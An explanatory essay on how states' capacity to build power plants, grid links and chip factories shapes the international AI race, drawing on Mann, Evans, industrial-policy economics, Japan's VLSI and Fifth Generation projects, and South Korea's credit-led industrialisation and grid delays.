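# How states' ability to build power and chips quickly affects the international AI race

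## What states do to build fast, and what frontier AI needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train and run these models in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they need power plants, transmission lines and money to pay for the equipment. Governments influence all three through the utilities they own or regulate, the permits they issue and the banks they control, and some can get projects built much faster than others.

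Suppose two governments each want a one-gigawatt data centre, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. One government owns its country's electricity company and can order it to connect the site, tell a state bank to lend the money, and assign the land. In the other country, private firms own the power lines, so the developer waits in a queue of projects that all want a grid connection, a regulator has to settle who pays for new lines, and neighbours who object can go to court. Both governments may eventually get their data centre. The effect on the international AI race depends on how long one country stays ahead in construction and whether that lead also gives it better AI models.

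Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster and spend less on safety because each fears the other will win. A difference in building speed could add to that pressure, since a government that expects a rival to overtake it has less reason to wait. Formal race models differ on how large such effects are.

### Deciding and carrying out decisions

A government that can give orders freely may still struggle to carry them out. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) argued that people use "the power of the state" in two different senses. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but he had trouble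 reaching those who lived far away. A modern tax office has no such freedom, yet it can collect income tax at source from nearly everyone.

Despotic and infrastructural power vary independently, so Mann derived four types of state from them. A feudal state has little of either. An imperial state's rulers can decide freely but have few means of enforcing their decisions. Today's capitalist democracies are "bureaucratic" states, where outside groups constrain the leaders but decisions, once made, are carried out everywhere. Authoritarian states have much of both powers, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came closest to this type. Mann thought even they probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for their despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He makes this point in passing and without measurements, but it suggests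 that a state which consults less will not automatically get more done.

State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is close to infrastructural power. For AI, it is the ability to get power plants, grid links, data centres and chip factories built. To carry out an order to connect a site, a utility needs transformers, engineers, suppliers with free production slots, and staff who know which substations have room. A country can be slow because it lacks the means to build, or because it has them but gives many people the right to object first. Mann thought capitalist democracies were weak against the dominant groups within them, and a large utility or landowner that opposes a new power line is one such group. A new law can shorten the objection process, but it does much less to fix a shortage of engineers.

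Estimates of time to power, the time from a data centre's approval to its first running chips, fit this picture reasonably well. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts it at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Only two months separate the Emirates, a federation of monarchies, from the United States, a democracy with busy courts, while eighteen months separate the United States from Germany. However, these are rough medians from completed and announced projects, and the American figure largely reflects favourable places such as Texas. They also leave out early planning and land permits, where consultation probably adds the most time. The real gap between the Emirates and the United States could well be wider.

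### The developmental state

A developmental state is one whose bureaucracy steers investment towards chosen industries through credit, protection and coordination with firms. The idea comes from studies of East Asia, beginning with Chalmers Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), which argued that the speed and form of Japan's growth could not be understood without its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Johnson called MITI a pilot agency, meaning a small, prestigious body that chooses which industries to favour and has enough influence over finance and trade to bring other ministries and firms along. He granted that other agents were important too and that the state did not always predominate.

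Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) reports that South Korea set stringent performance standards for the firms it subsidised, whereas Turkey and India mostly gave subsidies away. Her *Third World Industrialization* describes how Korean exporters got generous support but also faced strong pressure from a system of export targets. *East Asia's Challenge* (1990), in The American Prospect, draws the same contrast. It adds that every developmental state that moved its country beyond raw materials had disciplined its workers, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also disciplined business. A paper from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, calls such bargains "reciprocal control mechanisms" and stresses that officials must be able to monitor the standards. Robert Wade found a similarly active state in Taiwan, where many economists had seen a free market at work.

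Close ties between officials and firms can lead to corruption. In *Embedded Autonomy*, the sociologist Peter Evans (1995) tried to explain why some countries had such ties without firms gaining control of policy. Officials in these countries were hired on merit and could expect long careers, which gave them some loyalty to their own organisation and the ability to refuse a firm. They also had standing channels to industry through which both sides kept renegotiating goals and policies. Evans thought that neither feature would work alone. An isolated ministry would not know what firms could do and would have no one to rely on to carry out its plans. A well-connected but weak ministry would be unable to act independently of the firms it dealt with.

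Evans compared the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s, and sorted what their governments did into four roles. A "custodian" mainly polices firms, and a "demiurge" produces the goods itself through state companies. A "midwife" helps new firms into an industry, and "husbandry" means helping existing firms keep up with change. Korea relied more on midwifery and husbandry, and finished the 1980s with the largest and most robust industry of the three. Brazil and India put more effort into restrictive rules and state producers, which used up scarce administrative capacity. Both still built local industries that most analysts of the 1960s would have ruled out. Evans wrote that "aspiration without the requisite state capacity can lead to bungling", which can damage industries that were already doing well.

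Evans defined the types of state by how they recruit officials and deal with firms, which an observer can check before knowing whether their industries succeed. He did this to avoid a circular argument, since calling a state developmental because its industries succeeded would not explain their success. His sample is still small, with three countries and one industry.

### How directed credit works

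Directed credit is lending that the state steers to chosen firms or sectors, usually below market rates. South Korea favoured it, while Taiwan preferred tax incentives, according to *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a research review by Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024).

A government can direct credit by owning banks, setting up a development bank, or having the central bank lend at low rates to commercial banks that fund approved projects. A ministry or pilot agency then chooses the sectors it wants to grow, and the banks lend to firms in those sectors at a reduced rate. On a $5 billion loan for a power plant, a rate of 4 percent instead of 8 saves the borrower $200 million in the first year. Someone else bears that cost, whether savers who earn less on their deposits, taxpayers who cover the bank's losses, or firms outside the chosen sectors that find credit scarcer and more expensive.

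At 4 percent interest, more firms want loans than the banks can serve, so officials must choose among them. This gives the state leverage to attach conditions to a loan, such as connecting a certain number of megawatts by a certain date. It can also pay out the money in stages and stop if the firm falls behind. A firm that expects to need another cheap loan next year has good reason to meet the target.

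Directed credit can also save time when two investors are each waiting for the other. A utility is reluctant to run a power line to an empty site, and a developer is reluctant to build a data centre there without one. Economists call this a coordination failure, and a state bank that finances both projects at once removes the wait. Cheap loans may not be necessary. Juhász and colleagues note that a government could instead get the firms to commit at the same time, or guarantee their investments, and the guarantee costs nothing if the plan succeeds.

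The discretion that gives officials leverage also lets them favour their friends. A minister can keep lending to a well-connected firm that has missed its targets. Overcapacity can arise even when officials are honest, because cheap loans draw many firms into an industry at once and each plans for a market too small for all of them. Barwick and colleagues (2019), whose work on Chinese shipbuilding Juhász and colleagues review, found that production and investment subsidies were relatively effective but that subsidies for entering the industry led to inefficiency.

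Another problem is soft budgets, where firms expect the state to cover their losses and so have little reason to control costs or close failing plants. This happens in market economies too. The US government kept backing Solyndra, a maker of solar cells, long after it was clear that the company would never be viable. But a similar loan guarantee helped Tesla survive, and any lender that takes risks will have some failures. Juhász and colleagues conclude that governments don't need to pick winners consistently as long as they can "let losers go". Doing so requires clear benchmarks, close monitoring and a way to reverse course, and the political pressure against it can be considerable.

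### What changed in the economics

Industrial policy means government measures that aim to change what an economy produces, and directed credit is one of them. Most economists long doubted that governments could do it well. They argued that officials do not know where markets are failing, and that firms will lobby for help whether or not they deserve it. The industries that received the most support did tend to perform worst, even in Japan and South Korea, but Juhász and colleagues use a small model to show why that pattern proves little about whether the policies worked.

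Let A be an industry's growth rate if markets worked perfectly, and let θ, between 0 and 1, be the size of the market failure. Without help the industry grows at (1 − θ)A. A subsidy s closes part of the gap, at a cost of φα(s). The function α rises ever more steeply with the subsidy, and φ is high when government capacity is low. Growth is then

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

and the best subsidy is the one where a little more help adds exactly as much growth as it costs, or θA = φα′(s).

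In an invented example, A is 10 percent, φ is 10 and α(s) is s²/2. An industry with a small market failure (θ = 0.2) should get a subsidy of 0.2, which raises its growth from 8 percent to 8.2. An industry with a large one (θ = 0.6) should get 0.6, which raises its growth from 4 percent to 5.8. A researcher who compared the two would find the heavier subsidy next to the slower growth and might conclude that the subsidy did harm, even though it added 1.8 percentage points. A government that just subsidized its friends would leave the same pattern in the data. State capacity enters the model through φ. If φ doubles to 20, the best subsidy for the industry with the large failure falls to 0.3, and the gain from it halves to 0.9 percentage points.

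Newer studies try to avoid this problem by examining cases where support or protection arrived for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. Napoleon's blockade of Britain, for example, shielded some French regions from British competition more than others. The better-protected regions expanded mechanised cotton spinning, and the industry stayed there after the blockade ended. Results like this have made the literature more favourable to industrial policy, though not uniformly. Blonigen (2016) found that support for steel in developing countries worsened the export performance of industries further down the supply chain. Juhász and colleagues also acknowledge that a natural experiment cannot show how well a government facing lobbyists would choose its targets. They want more research on how to run such policies, and some of their examples come from outside East Asia. At the US defence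 research agency DARPA and its offshoots, programme directors on three-year terms work closely with the firms and researchers they fund, and they add or delete milestones in nearly half of the projects. Evans described a fairly similar relationship between government and firms in Korea.

### From power plant to model

High-voltage lines carry electricity from a power plant to a substation near the data centre, where transformers lower the voltage. Getting this grid connection can take longer than constructing the data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the wait can be five years or more in much of the United Kingdom. Some developers avoid the wait by using on-site power, also called behind-the-meter power, which they generate with gas turbines or solar panels next to the data centre.

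AI chips use only about 40 percent of a data centre's power, according to *AI energy use*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The rest goes to other server parts, networking and cooling, or is lost along the way. The chips have their own supply chain, which includes advanced factories and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked memory that few firms can make. Training a model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. Chips then run the finished model for its users. Compute is the computing power available for both jobs. It requires both chips and electricity, so chips waiting in a warehouse for a grid connection provide none.

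Comparisons between countries often mix up two units. A gigawatt measures capacity, the rate at which a plant can produce electricity or a data centre can draw it. A terawatt-hour measures the total energy produced or used over a period. A data centre that draws a steady gigawatt for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours.

A power plant's nameplate capacity (its maximum output on paper) can mislead, because plants rarely run at full output all year. A one-gigawatt solar farm that averages 20 percent of its maximum generates about 1.75 terawatt-hours a year. Five such farms would match the annual consumption of a one-gigawatt data centre but supply nothing at midnight. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant running at 90 percent would generate almost 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, day and night. Adding 100 gigawatts of solar panels therefore doesn't give a country enough power for a hundred one-gigawatt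 data centres. Grid planners look instead at how much capacity they can rely on when demand peaks, which for wind and solar is usually a fraction of the nameplate figure unless they are paired with batteries.

OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas shows roughly how many chips a given amount of power can run. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the site was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts by December 2025. That is just over two kilowatts per chip, and at that rate a gigawatt can run somewhat under half a million chips.

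Chips also differ in speed. Analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed, so 100,000 chips that are each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 count as 250,000. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, a gigawatt of new chips does about twice as much computing as a gigawatt of chips from two years earlier. A country that can only get older chips can partly compensate by using more electricity, if it can get enough of them.

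AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace held, a data centre that matched the largest site when it was approved would be about a fifth of the size of the largest site when it opened if it took 24 months to build (the American estimate), and about one-eighteenth if it took 42 months (the German estimate).

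## Japan's chip and computer projects, 1976–1992

In 1976 MITI, the Japanese ministry that Johnson called a pilot agency, brought five competing electronics companies into a joint project on chip manufacture. Within ten years Japanese firms had taken most of the world market for memory chips, and nearly all the American companies that sold them had left the market. In 1982 the ministry began a second project, to build computers for artificial intelligence. Governments in the United States and Europe feared that Japan would overtake them again and started their own programmes, but this did not happen. The same ministry organised both projects with many of the same companies, so comparing them helps to show which problems a state can coordinate well.

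### A laboratory shared by rivals

In the mid-1970s Japanese computer makers expected IBM, the American company that dominated their industry, to bring out a new line of computers by 1980 using very large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts many thousands of transistors on one chip. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara 1983) traces the plan for a joint laboratory to politicians of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. The companies opposed it, and MITI was sceptical too, since it had pushed six computer makers into three pairs in 1971 and even the partners had barely cooperated. *"Hybrid" Organizations*, from the US National Academies, credits the idea to officials at MITI and its electronics laboratory. The companies still took part because they wanted the subsidy.

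The project ran from 1976 to 1980 and included Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. It cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million), of which the government provided 30 billion in interest-free loans. METI (formerly MITI) gives almost the same figures. The National Academies put the state's share at 60 percent, which conflicts with both accounts. They add that the companies had to repay the money only if they profited from the technology. These were generous terms for directed credit, since the state also bore the risk that the research would fail.

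Sakakibara reports that the project's annual spending was two or three times what the five companies could otherwise have spent on chip research. But the head of the American company Texas Instruments said his company spent that kind of money on its own.

About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the companies, worked in a wing of NEC's central laboratories in Kawasaki. The companies had argued over the site for half a year. According to *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004), the laboratory had its own entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain nothing from being next door. Each of the six research teams mixed people from different companies. Three teams worked on drawing finer patterns on silicon, and the others on silicon crystals, processing and testing. Research closer to products stayed in separate laboratories, where the companies exchanged little information.

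Yasuo Tarui, who directed the joint laboratory, later said it succeeded partly because it limited its work to basic problems that all the companies shared, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. For example, silicon wafers that warp during manufacture cause trouble for every chip maker, and a company reveals few secrets by studying the problem with a rival.

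Even so, agreeing on the research topics took about a year. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who managed the project, said the confrontation between the companies "looked like a quarrel". He let them argue, and spent many evenings over four years drinking with the researchers to hear their complaints. Each company still evaluated its own employees, because Nebashi worried that people on loan would feel cut off from their careers.

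The laboratory developed three kinds of machine that used electron beams to draw lines a micrometre wide or less. One of the project's main technical forecasts was that chip makers would need such machines in the 1980s. Sigurdson explains that this was wrong because the older optical method kept improving. Nikon and Canon, which had supplied equipment to the project without sharing in its results, later took much of the world market for optical machines from an American company. Some company insiders told Sigurdson that only equipment makers benefited from the project. That seems too harsh, but Japanese chip makers did prosper despite the mistaken forecast.

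### How much the project explains

Japanese chipmakers did best in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. The high-bandwidth memory in today's AI systems is stacked DRAM. DRAM chips from different companies are interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price and reliability, which depend heavily on manufacturing skill. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, reports that the American share of the DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 percent to about 75 percent. According to METI, Japan's share of the world market for all chips rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988.

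Irwin thinks that people sympathetic to the American chip industry have "wholly exaggerated" MITI's part in this. Japanese chip makers often had close ties to a large bank, which probably helped them survive downturns, while American firms faced expensive credit, a strong dollar and quality problems. The timing also suggests that the project doesn't deserve most of the credit. Irwin notes in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996) that Japanese producers had already made inroads with one generation of DRAM and surprised their American rivals with the next in 1978, two years before the project ended.

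The subsidies look small or substantial depending on the comparison. METI estimates government support at no more than 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the five companies' total sales, which included computers and many other products. Sigurdson puts the project's research money at 3 to 4 percent of semiconductor sales in the early years. The project probably helped the firms catch up faster than they already were, and it spread manufacturing knowledge among them. It is hard to say how much of the market they would have won without it.

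MITI's overall record is also open to doubt. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993) found that a disproportionate amount of Japanese industrial support went to slow-growing sectors, and found no evidence that it raised productivity. Slow growth among supported industries proves little by itself, because a sensible government may help most where markets work worst, as in Juhász and colleagues' model. The lack of productivity gains is harder to explain away, and it counts against the idea that MITI was generally good at choosing industries. But a study of whole sectors over 35 years cannot isolate one four-year laboratory's effect on chip manufacturing.

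### The Fifth Generation

MITI began planning its AI project in 1979, announced it in 1981 and opened a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), in 1982. The planners counted four earlier generations of computers and wanted the fifth to reason with stored knowledge. ICOT's description, *Aim of the Project*, names logic programming and parallel processing as the project's two technical foundations.

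In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose the programmer enters the facts that Kawasaki is in Kanagawa and Kanagawa is in Japan, and the rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. The computer can then conclude that Kawasaki is in Japan, although nobody entered that fact. With thousands of rules, it may have to try an enormous number of combinations before it finds an answer, so ICOT designed machines in which many processors would search in parallel.

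The press expected the Fifth Generation project to be on the scale of the American moon landing, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) recalled the plan as a "multibillion-dollar effort". The project employed about 100 young engineers and actually cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Averaged over ten years, its annual spending was less than a third of the VLSI project's.

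ICOT built its parallel machines and the software to run them. Ehud Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who evaluated the project at its end, thought it had reached its technological goals. Its applications showed that logic programming was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. Shapiro partly blamed the schedule, which left little time for applications, but thought it mattered more that the people who developed them had no need for them. A June 1992 New York Times report, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said the project had missed many of its goals and produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The report did credit the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

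Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, object that the project's purpose was basic research for the international community, not Japan's competitiveness. The openness of ICOT's work supports this view. However, the original goals that Shapiro quotes also included systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade", and the project fell well short of that.

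One reason was its choice of hardware. ICOT's planners, like many American researchers, assumed that general-purpose computers would always be too slow for AI. When cheap general-purpose workstations arrived and improved quickly, the companies in the project wanted to switch to them, but MITI kept to the original plan, according to MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), a review of Scott Callon's book on the ministry's research consortia. Callon argues that taxpayers and the finance ministry expected to see a physical machine for their money, whereas progress on ordinary workstations would have been hidden in software. Futuristic research also caused less trade friction with the United States than a product that might sell there.

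The other reason was that nobody knew how to build what the planners had promised. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, John McCarthy (1983) described asking at ICOT who was working on common-sense reasoning, which was his own field and one of the project's goals, and being told "no-one". He expected the parallel machines to succeed because they were straightforward engineering, but thought that common sense required scientific discoveries that no schedule could guarantee. Frontier AI eventually came from a different approach, in which models learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules that programmers write.

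### Catching up and leading

The VLSI researchers knew what they had to match and roughly when IBM would have it. They could measure progress by the width of a circuit line or the purity of a crystal. Sakakibara adds that the project was well timed because by the mid-1970s the field had many promising ideas that needed systematic testing, and a hundred people could divide that work. If one method failed, as electron beams partly did, companies could use another to reach the same goal.

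Chip manufacture was also simpler then. Fujimura (2009) explains in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* that the pattern-drawing equipment almost entirely determined how small a chip's features could be. The project's members could therefore concentrate on that equipment without worrying about how it would interact with every other step. From the mid-1990s, when its chip industry was in decline, Japan tried to repeat the formula, with much less success. In the early 2000s, two consortia in the same building did nearly the same research on new insulating materials. Their planners had assigned the choice of material to one and the transistor design to the other, but neither could do its part without working on both.

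ICOT had no leader to follow, and its planners had to commit to a language and a type of machine in 1982, when they knew least about what would work. The commitment became a handicap once the industry adopted other approaches. McCarthy raised a similar problem with American proposals to answer Japan with a crash programme like Apollo. He argued that Apollo could cut everything outside its plan because the plan covered every step to the moon and needed no new science, whereas in AI nobody could tell which research was safe to cut. He preferred to let researchers propose their own projects and compete for money.

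*Divided Sun* (Callon, 1995) gives a less flattering account of the VLSI project and argues that the consortia's cooperation was often a show that hid fierce rivalry. When engineers from NEC and Hitachi came to a Fujitsu site for a MITI supercomputer project, Fujitsu barred them from the bus to the railway station in case they overheard trade secrets. Callon considers the VLSI project at most a partial success, and thinks it worked because the companies were short of money and afraid of IBM, whereas by the 1980s their most dangerous competitors were each other.

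Callon's account qualifies the argument about known targets but does not refute it. The supercomputer project required Fujitsu to give its rivals detailed information about an existing product, and Fujitsu refused. The VLSI laboratory made no such demands because it left product development to the companies. A shared target therefore seems to help most when all the participants are behind and can work together on problems that precede product development. Two projects are too few to separate this effect from those of money and timing, and the VLSI project had both a larger annual budget and an easier task.

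### The alarm abroad

American officials were worried about Japanese competition before they heard of Japan's Fifth Generation AI project. In October 1980, the trade subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee warned that the United States seemed to be falling behind Japan in some high-technology industries. The project's announcement a year later was a shock, as Gaines recalls in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, and Western researchers quickly reoriented their work to match the project.

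The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum led a group that built expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to problems in fields such as medicine. He and McCorduck argued that this kind of work would dominate computing by the 1990s and that the United States would be in deep trouble without an organised effort to compete. Reviewing the book, McCarthy pointed out that ICOT then had about forty engineers and was a tiny part of Japan's computer research. He also disliked the apocalyptic tone of the public discussion, as if only one country's computer industry could survive.

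| Programme | Start | Money | What it mainly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a US company consortium | 1982 | Paid for by member companies | Fear of a Japanese lead in computers and AI |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US Defense Department | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | The same fear, along with military aims |
| Alvey programme, Britain | 1983 | About £350 million, including £200 million from the government | The same fear, along with weakness in chips and software |
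| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's forerunner) in its first phase, half of it public | General weakness in information technology |
| SEMATECH, a US chip-making consortium | 1987 | About $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department | Lost chip markets |
| Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative (JESSI) | 1989 | About $3.5 billion planned, later cut to $2.4 billion | Lost chip markets |

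The motives overlapped, since Strategic Computing was to produce military systems, such as tanks that could navigate on their own, that the Defense Department had reasons to want whatever Japan did. Still, the responses to ICOT clearly differed from the later ones to Japanese chips, because ICOT was barely a year old and had taken no customers from anyone when the first AI programmes began. People feared it largely because Japan was winning in memory chips. They assumed that the same ministry and companies could repeat that success, and underestimated how different the two tasks were.

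The programmes may have funded useful research, but the alarm also had drawbacks. McCarthy complained that hopes of quick applications had drawn too many students in the United States and Britain away from basic research.

Responses to real losses were not always effective either. JESSI brought together Europe's chip makers, equipment suppliers and research institutes, and produced several technical advances. But Sigurdson doubts that these advances justified the expense, since Europe's market share fell during the first half of the 1990s.

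### The 1986 Semiconductor Agreement

In 1985 demand for computers slowed and the market for memory chips shrank by 60 percent. Every American company that sold DRAM to others left the business except Texas Instruments and Micron. Japanese firms also lost heavily. Irwin cites an official estimate that three-quarters of the American companies' revenue decline that year came from falling demand and only a quarter from lost market share. But American producers accused Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan.

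Japan signed an agreement with the United States in 1986 under threat of duties. It promised to stop dumping chips in the American market and, more vaguely, elsewhere. In a secret letter, it also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly over 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. MITI then asked chip makers to reduce output so that export prices would rise. It could not legally force them to, and many were slow to comply. American officials saw the delay as bad faith, and in 1987 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million of Japanese imports. According to some reports, MITI was secretly pleased because the tariffs showed the companies that they should listen to it.

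Japan and the United States were military allies, so the episode is an imperfect guide to the rivalry between the United States and China. Neither ally had to treat the other's progress as a military threat. MITI agreed in 1980 to license the VLSI patents to American companies, and by one estimate the VLSI project spent a quarter to a third of its money on American equipment. The United States could count on buying memory chips from Japan even if it lost its lead in making them, and it could put pressure on the Japanese government, which depended on it for defence.

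The agreement did little to restore American memory production. By restricting supply, it gave Japanese producers a windfall, with reported profits of $1.2 billion in 1988 on one generation of DRAM alone. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the minimum prices hurt American industry more than Japanese industry, partly because they did not apply inside Japan, which gave chip users there an advantage. Texas Instruments and Micron gained, but the companies that had left the memory business did not return. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, a year later than planned. The American chip industry recovered mainly by concentrating on microprocessors and custom chips, which Irwin thinks had little to do with the agreement. High DRAM prices also brought South Korean companies into the market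 faster, since the restraints did not cover them.

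## South Korea: state credit for chips, delays on the grid

The South Korean companies that gained from high memory prices in the late 1980s belonged to conglomerates that had grown on state credit in the 1970s. Two of these companies, Samsung and the firm now called SK hynix, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory today. But a large data centre in South Korea takes about 40 months to start up, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. As of June 2026, they knew of no major AI chip cluster operating there. The main obstacle is the power grid, although the state controls the company that runs it.

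### Credit for heavy industry

The Heavy and Chemical Industry drive of 1973–1979 began as a defence policy. In 1969 President Nixon said that America's Asian allies should be primarily responsible for their own defence, and by early 1971 he had withdrawn a third of the American soldiers in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee wanted the country to make its own weapons, which first required better steel, machinery and electronics. The drive also favoured shipbuilding, petrochemicals and nonferrous metals. Foreign lenders had doubted such plans. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, writes that the World Bank helped to block a Korean steel mill in 1969 because it thought the country had no comparative advantage in steel.

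Park's government could go ahead because it controlled the banks. It had nationalised them in 1961 and still held controlling stakes in the 1970s. Lane reports that half of all domestic credit was "policy loans", with interest rates averaging five percentage points below the benchmark. Foreign loans were especially valuable. A firm needed the government's approval to borrow from a foreign bank, and a state-controlled bank then guaranteed the debt. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) calculates that borrowers paid about 1 percent interest after inflation. Firms that had to use the unofficial domestic loan market paid roughly 15 to 25 percent. The conglomerates (chaebol) could not own banks, so they had few ways to grow without the state's approval.

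Officials judged these firms by the export targets that Amsden described, partly because foreign buyers had no reason to favour a well-connected company. KEI's *Industrial Policy* quotes Park's target of $10 billion in annual exports by the early 1980s. But Choi and Levchenko find that the foreign loans had no significant effect on exports until after the first decade, so officials must have supported many heavy-industry firms for years before they had export results to judge.

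### What the drive achieved

Between 1973 and 1979 the favoured sectors' share of manufacturing output rose from 40 to 56 percent, but they might have grown without help. Lane, who also co-wrote the review by Juhász and colleagues, compared the industries named in the drive's laws with other manufacturing industries. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1973, so he used the untargeted industries to estimate how the targeted ones would have grown without the drive. On average, output in the targeted industries rose by 128 percent relative to the others, and labour productivity by 17 percent. At that rate, if an untargeted industry doubled its output, a similar targeted one would have grown to about four and a half times its original size. Lane's coarser data, which start in 1967 instead of 1970, imply a smaller relative gain in output of about 77 percent.

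Comparing targeted industries with others would exaggerate the benefit if the drive had left the others short of money, but Lane finds no fall in their investment. Some of them gained from cheaper materials, which would make the estimate too low. The evidence that the drive made targeted industries more efficient is weaker than the evidence that it made them larger. In the 1980s, targeted plants produced only 0 to 6 percent more than others from the same labour and capital. Lane studies the loans, tax breaks and duty exemptions as a package, so he cannot show how much the credit contributed. He leaves the drive's costs and its effect on the whole economy to later research.

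Choi and Levchenko can say more about credit because they collected the loan contracts from the national archives. They found 369 contracts with manufacturers, worth $18.7 billion in 2015 dollars, or 17 percent of South Korea's GDP in 1972. About 9 percent of the firms in their data received such a loan. Officials may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway, so simply comparing these firms with the rest could mislead. The study instead uses the fact that the drive also favoured nine regions in the southeast. It measures the gap between firms in targeted and untargeted sectors in those regions and compares it with the same gap elsewhere in the country.

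Doubling a firm's credit in the 1970s raised its sales growth between the early 1980s and the late 2000s by 8.3 percentage points in total, or about 0.3 points a year. The subsidised firms also became more productive and did not charge higher markups, so market power probably doesn't explain their growth. The main statistical weakness is that region and sector together predict who got loans only moderately well. In several versions of the analysis, this link is weaker than the usual standard for the method, although tests designed for that problem still indicate an effect. There was no detectable difference in growth before 1973, but one version of this check is too imprecise to be reassuring.

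Choi and Levchenko estimated the effect on the whole country with a model in which firms become more productive by producing more, but cannot borrow enough to expand. They conclude that welfare would have been 3 to 4 percent lower without the drive. The model includes losses at firms displaced by subsidised ones, but most of the benefit comes from its assumptions about learning. NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* discusses their paper alongside a study of individual plants, under the subtitle "Growth with Inefficiency". According to Choi and Levchenko, the plant study found that the drive worsened the allocation of resources between producers. Both findings can be true, since a subsidised firm may learn a great deal while a better firm goes without capital.

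Neither Lane nor Choi and Levchenko estimate the harm done by repression. In August 1972 an emergency decree voided the contracts on the informal loan market, which held about 30 percent of domestic credit, and capped interest on the reported loans at 8 percent. This rescued indebted companies at the expense of the people who had lent to them. Two months later Park dissolved the National Assembly and suspended the constitution, and his government then jailed critics and suppressed independent unions. The state guarantees also left the public liable for private debts. Critics blamed idle factories, and much of the downturn that followed Park's assassination in 1979, on the industrial drive.

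The drive is linked only indirectly to the memory industry. Samsung began making DRAM in 1983, using a design licensed from the American company Micron, and Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) also entered the business. These groups had come out of the 1970s with engineers, export experience and other businesses that could cover years of losses on chips. By then the government was loosening its control of the banks and turning to shared research instead, including a joint project on 4-megabit memory chips that began in 1986. This approach is close to what Evans called husbandry. Lane's data also end in 1986, so the evidence that the drive led to today's memory industry is more historical than statistical.

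### Why power lines take so long

KEPCO, the state-controlled utility, planned to finish a high-voltage line in 2019 to carry power from nuclear and coal plants on the east coast to the Seoul area. At the start of November 2026, the 4.6-trillion-won project was still waiting for a converter station in Hanam, a city on Seoul's eastern edge. The station would turn the line's direct current into the alternating current that the local grid uses. Seoul Shinmun's *Will the 4.6 Trillion Won Power Route Be Blocked at the Last Gate?* (2026) describes opposition from the city and its residents, and fifteen rounds of talks without a result.

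Kim (2026) reports in *Expansion of East Seoul Converter Station Set to Restart* that residents' representatives accepted a plan after the seventeenth round of talks. Safety checks will run alongside construction, which stopped two years ago and should now resume. The delay had little to do with a lack of industrial skill, since South Korea has its own cable industry. Jeong (2026), in *Taihan Cable Wins East Coast Transmission Order*, describes a domestic company's 146-billion-won contract for the same line.

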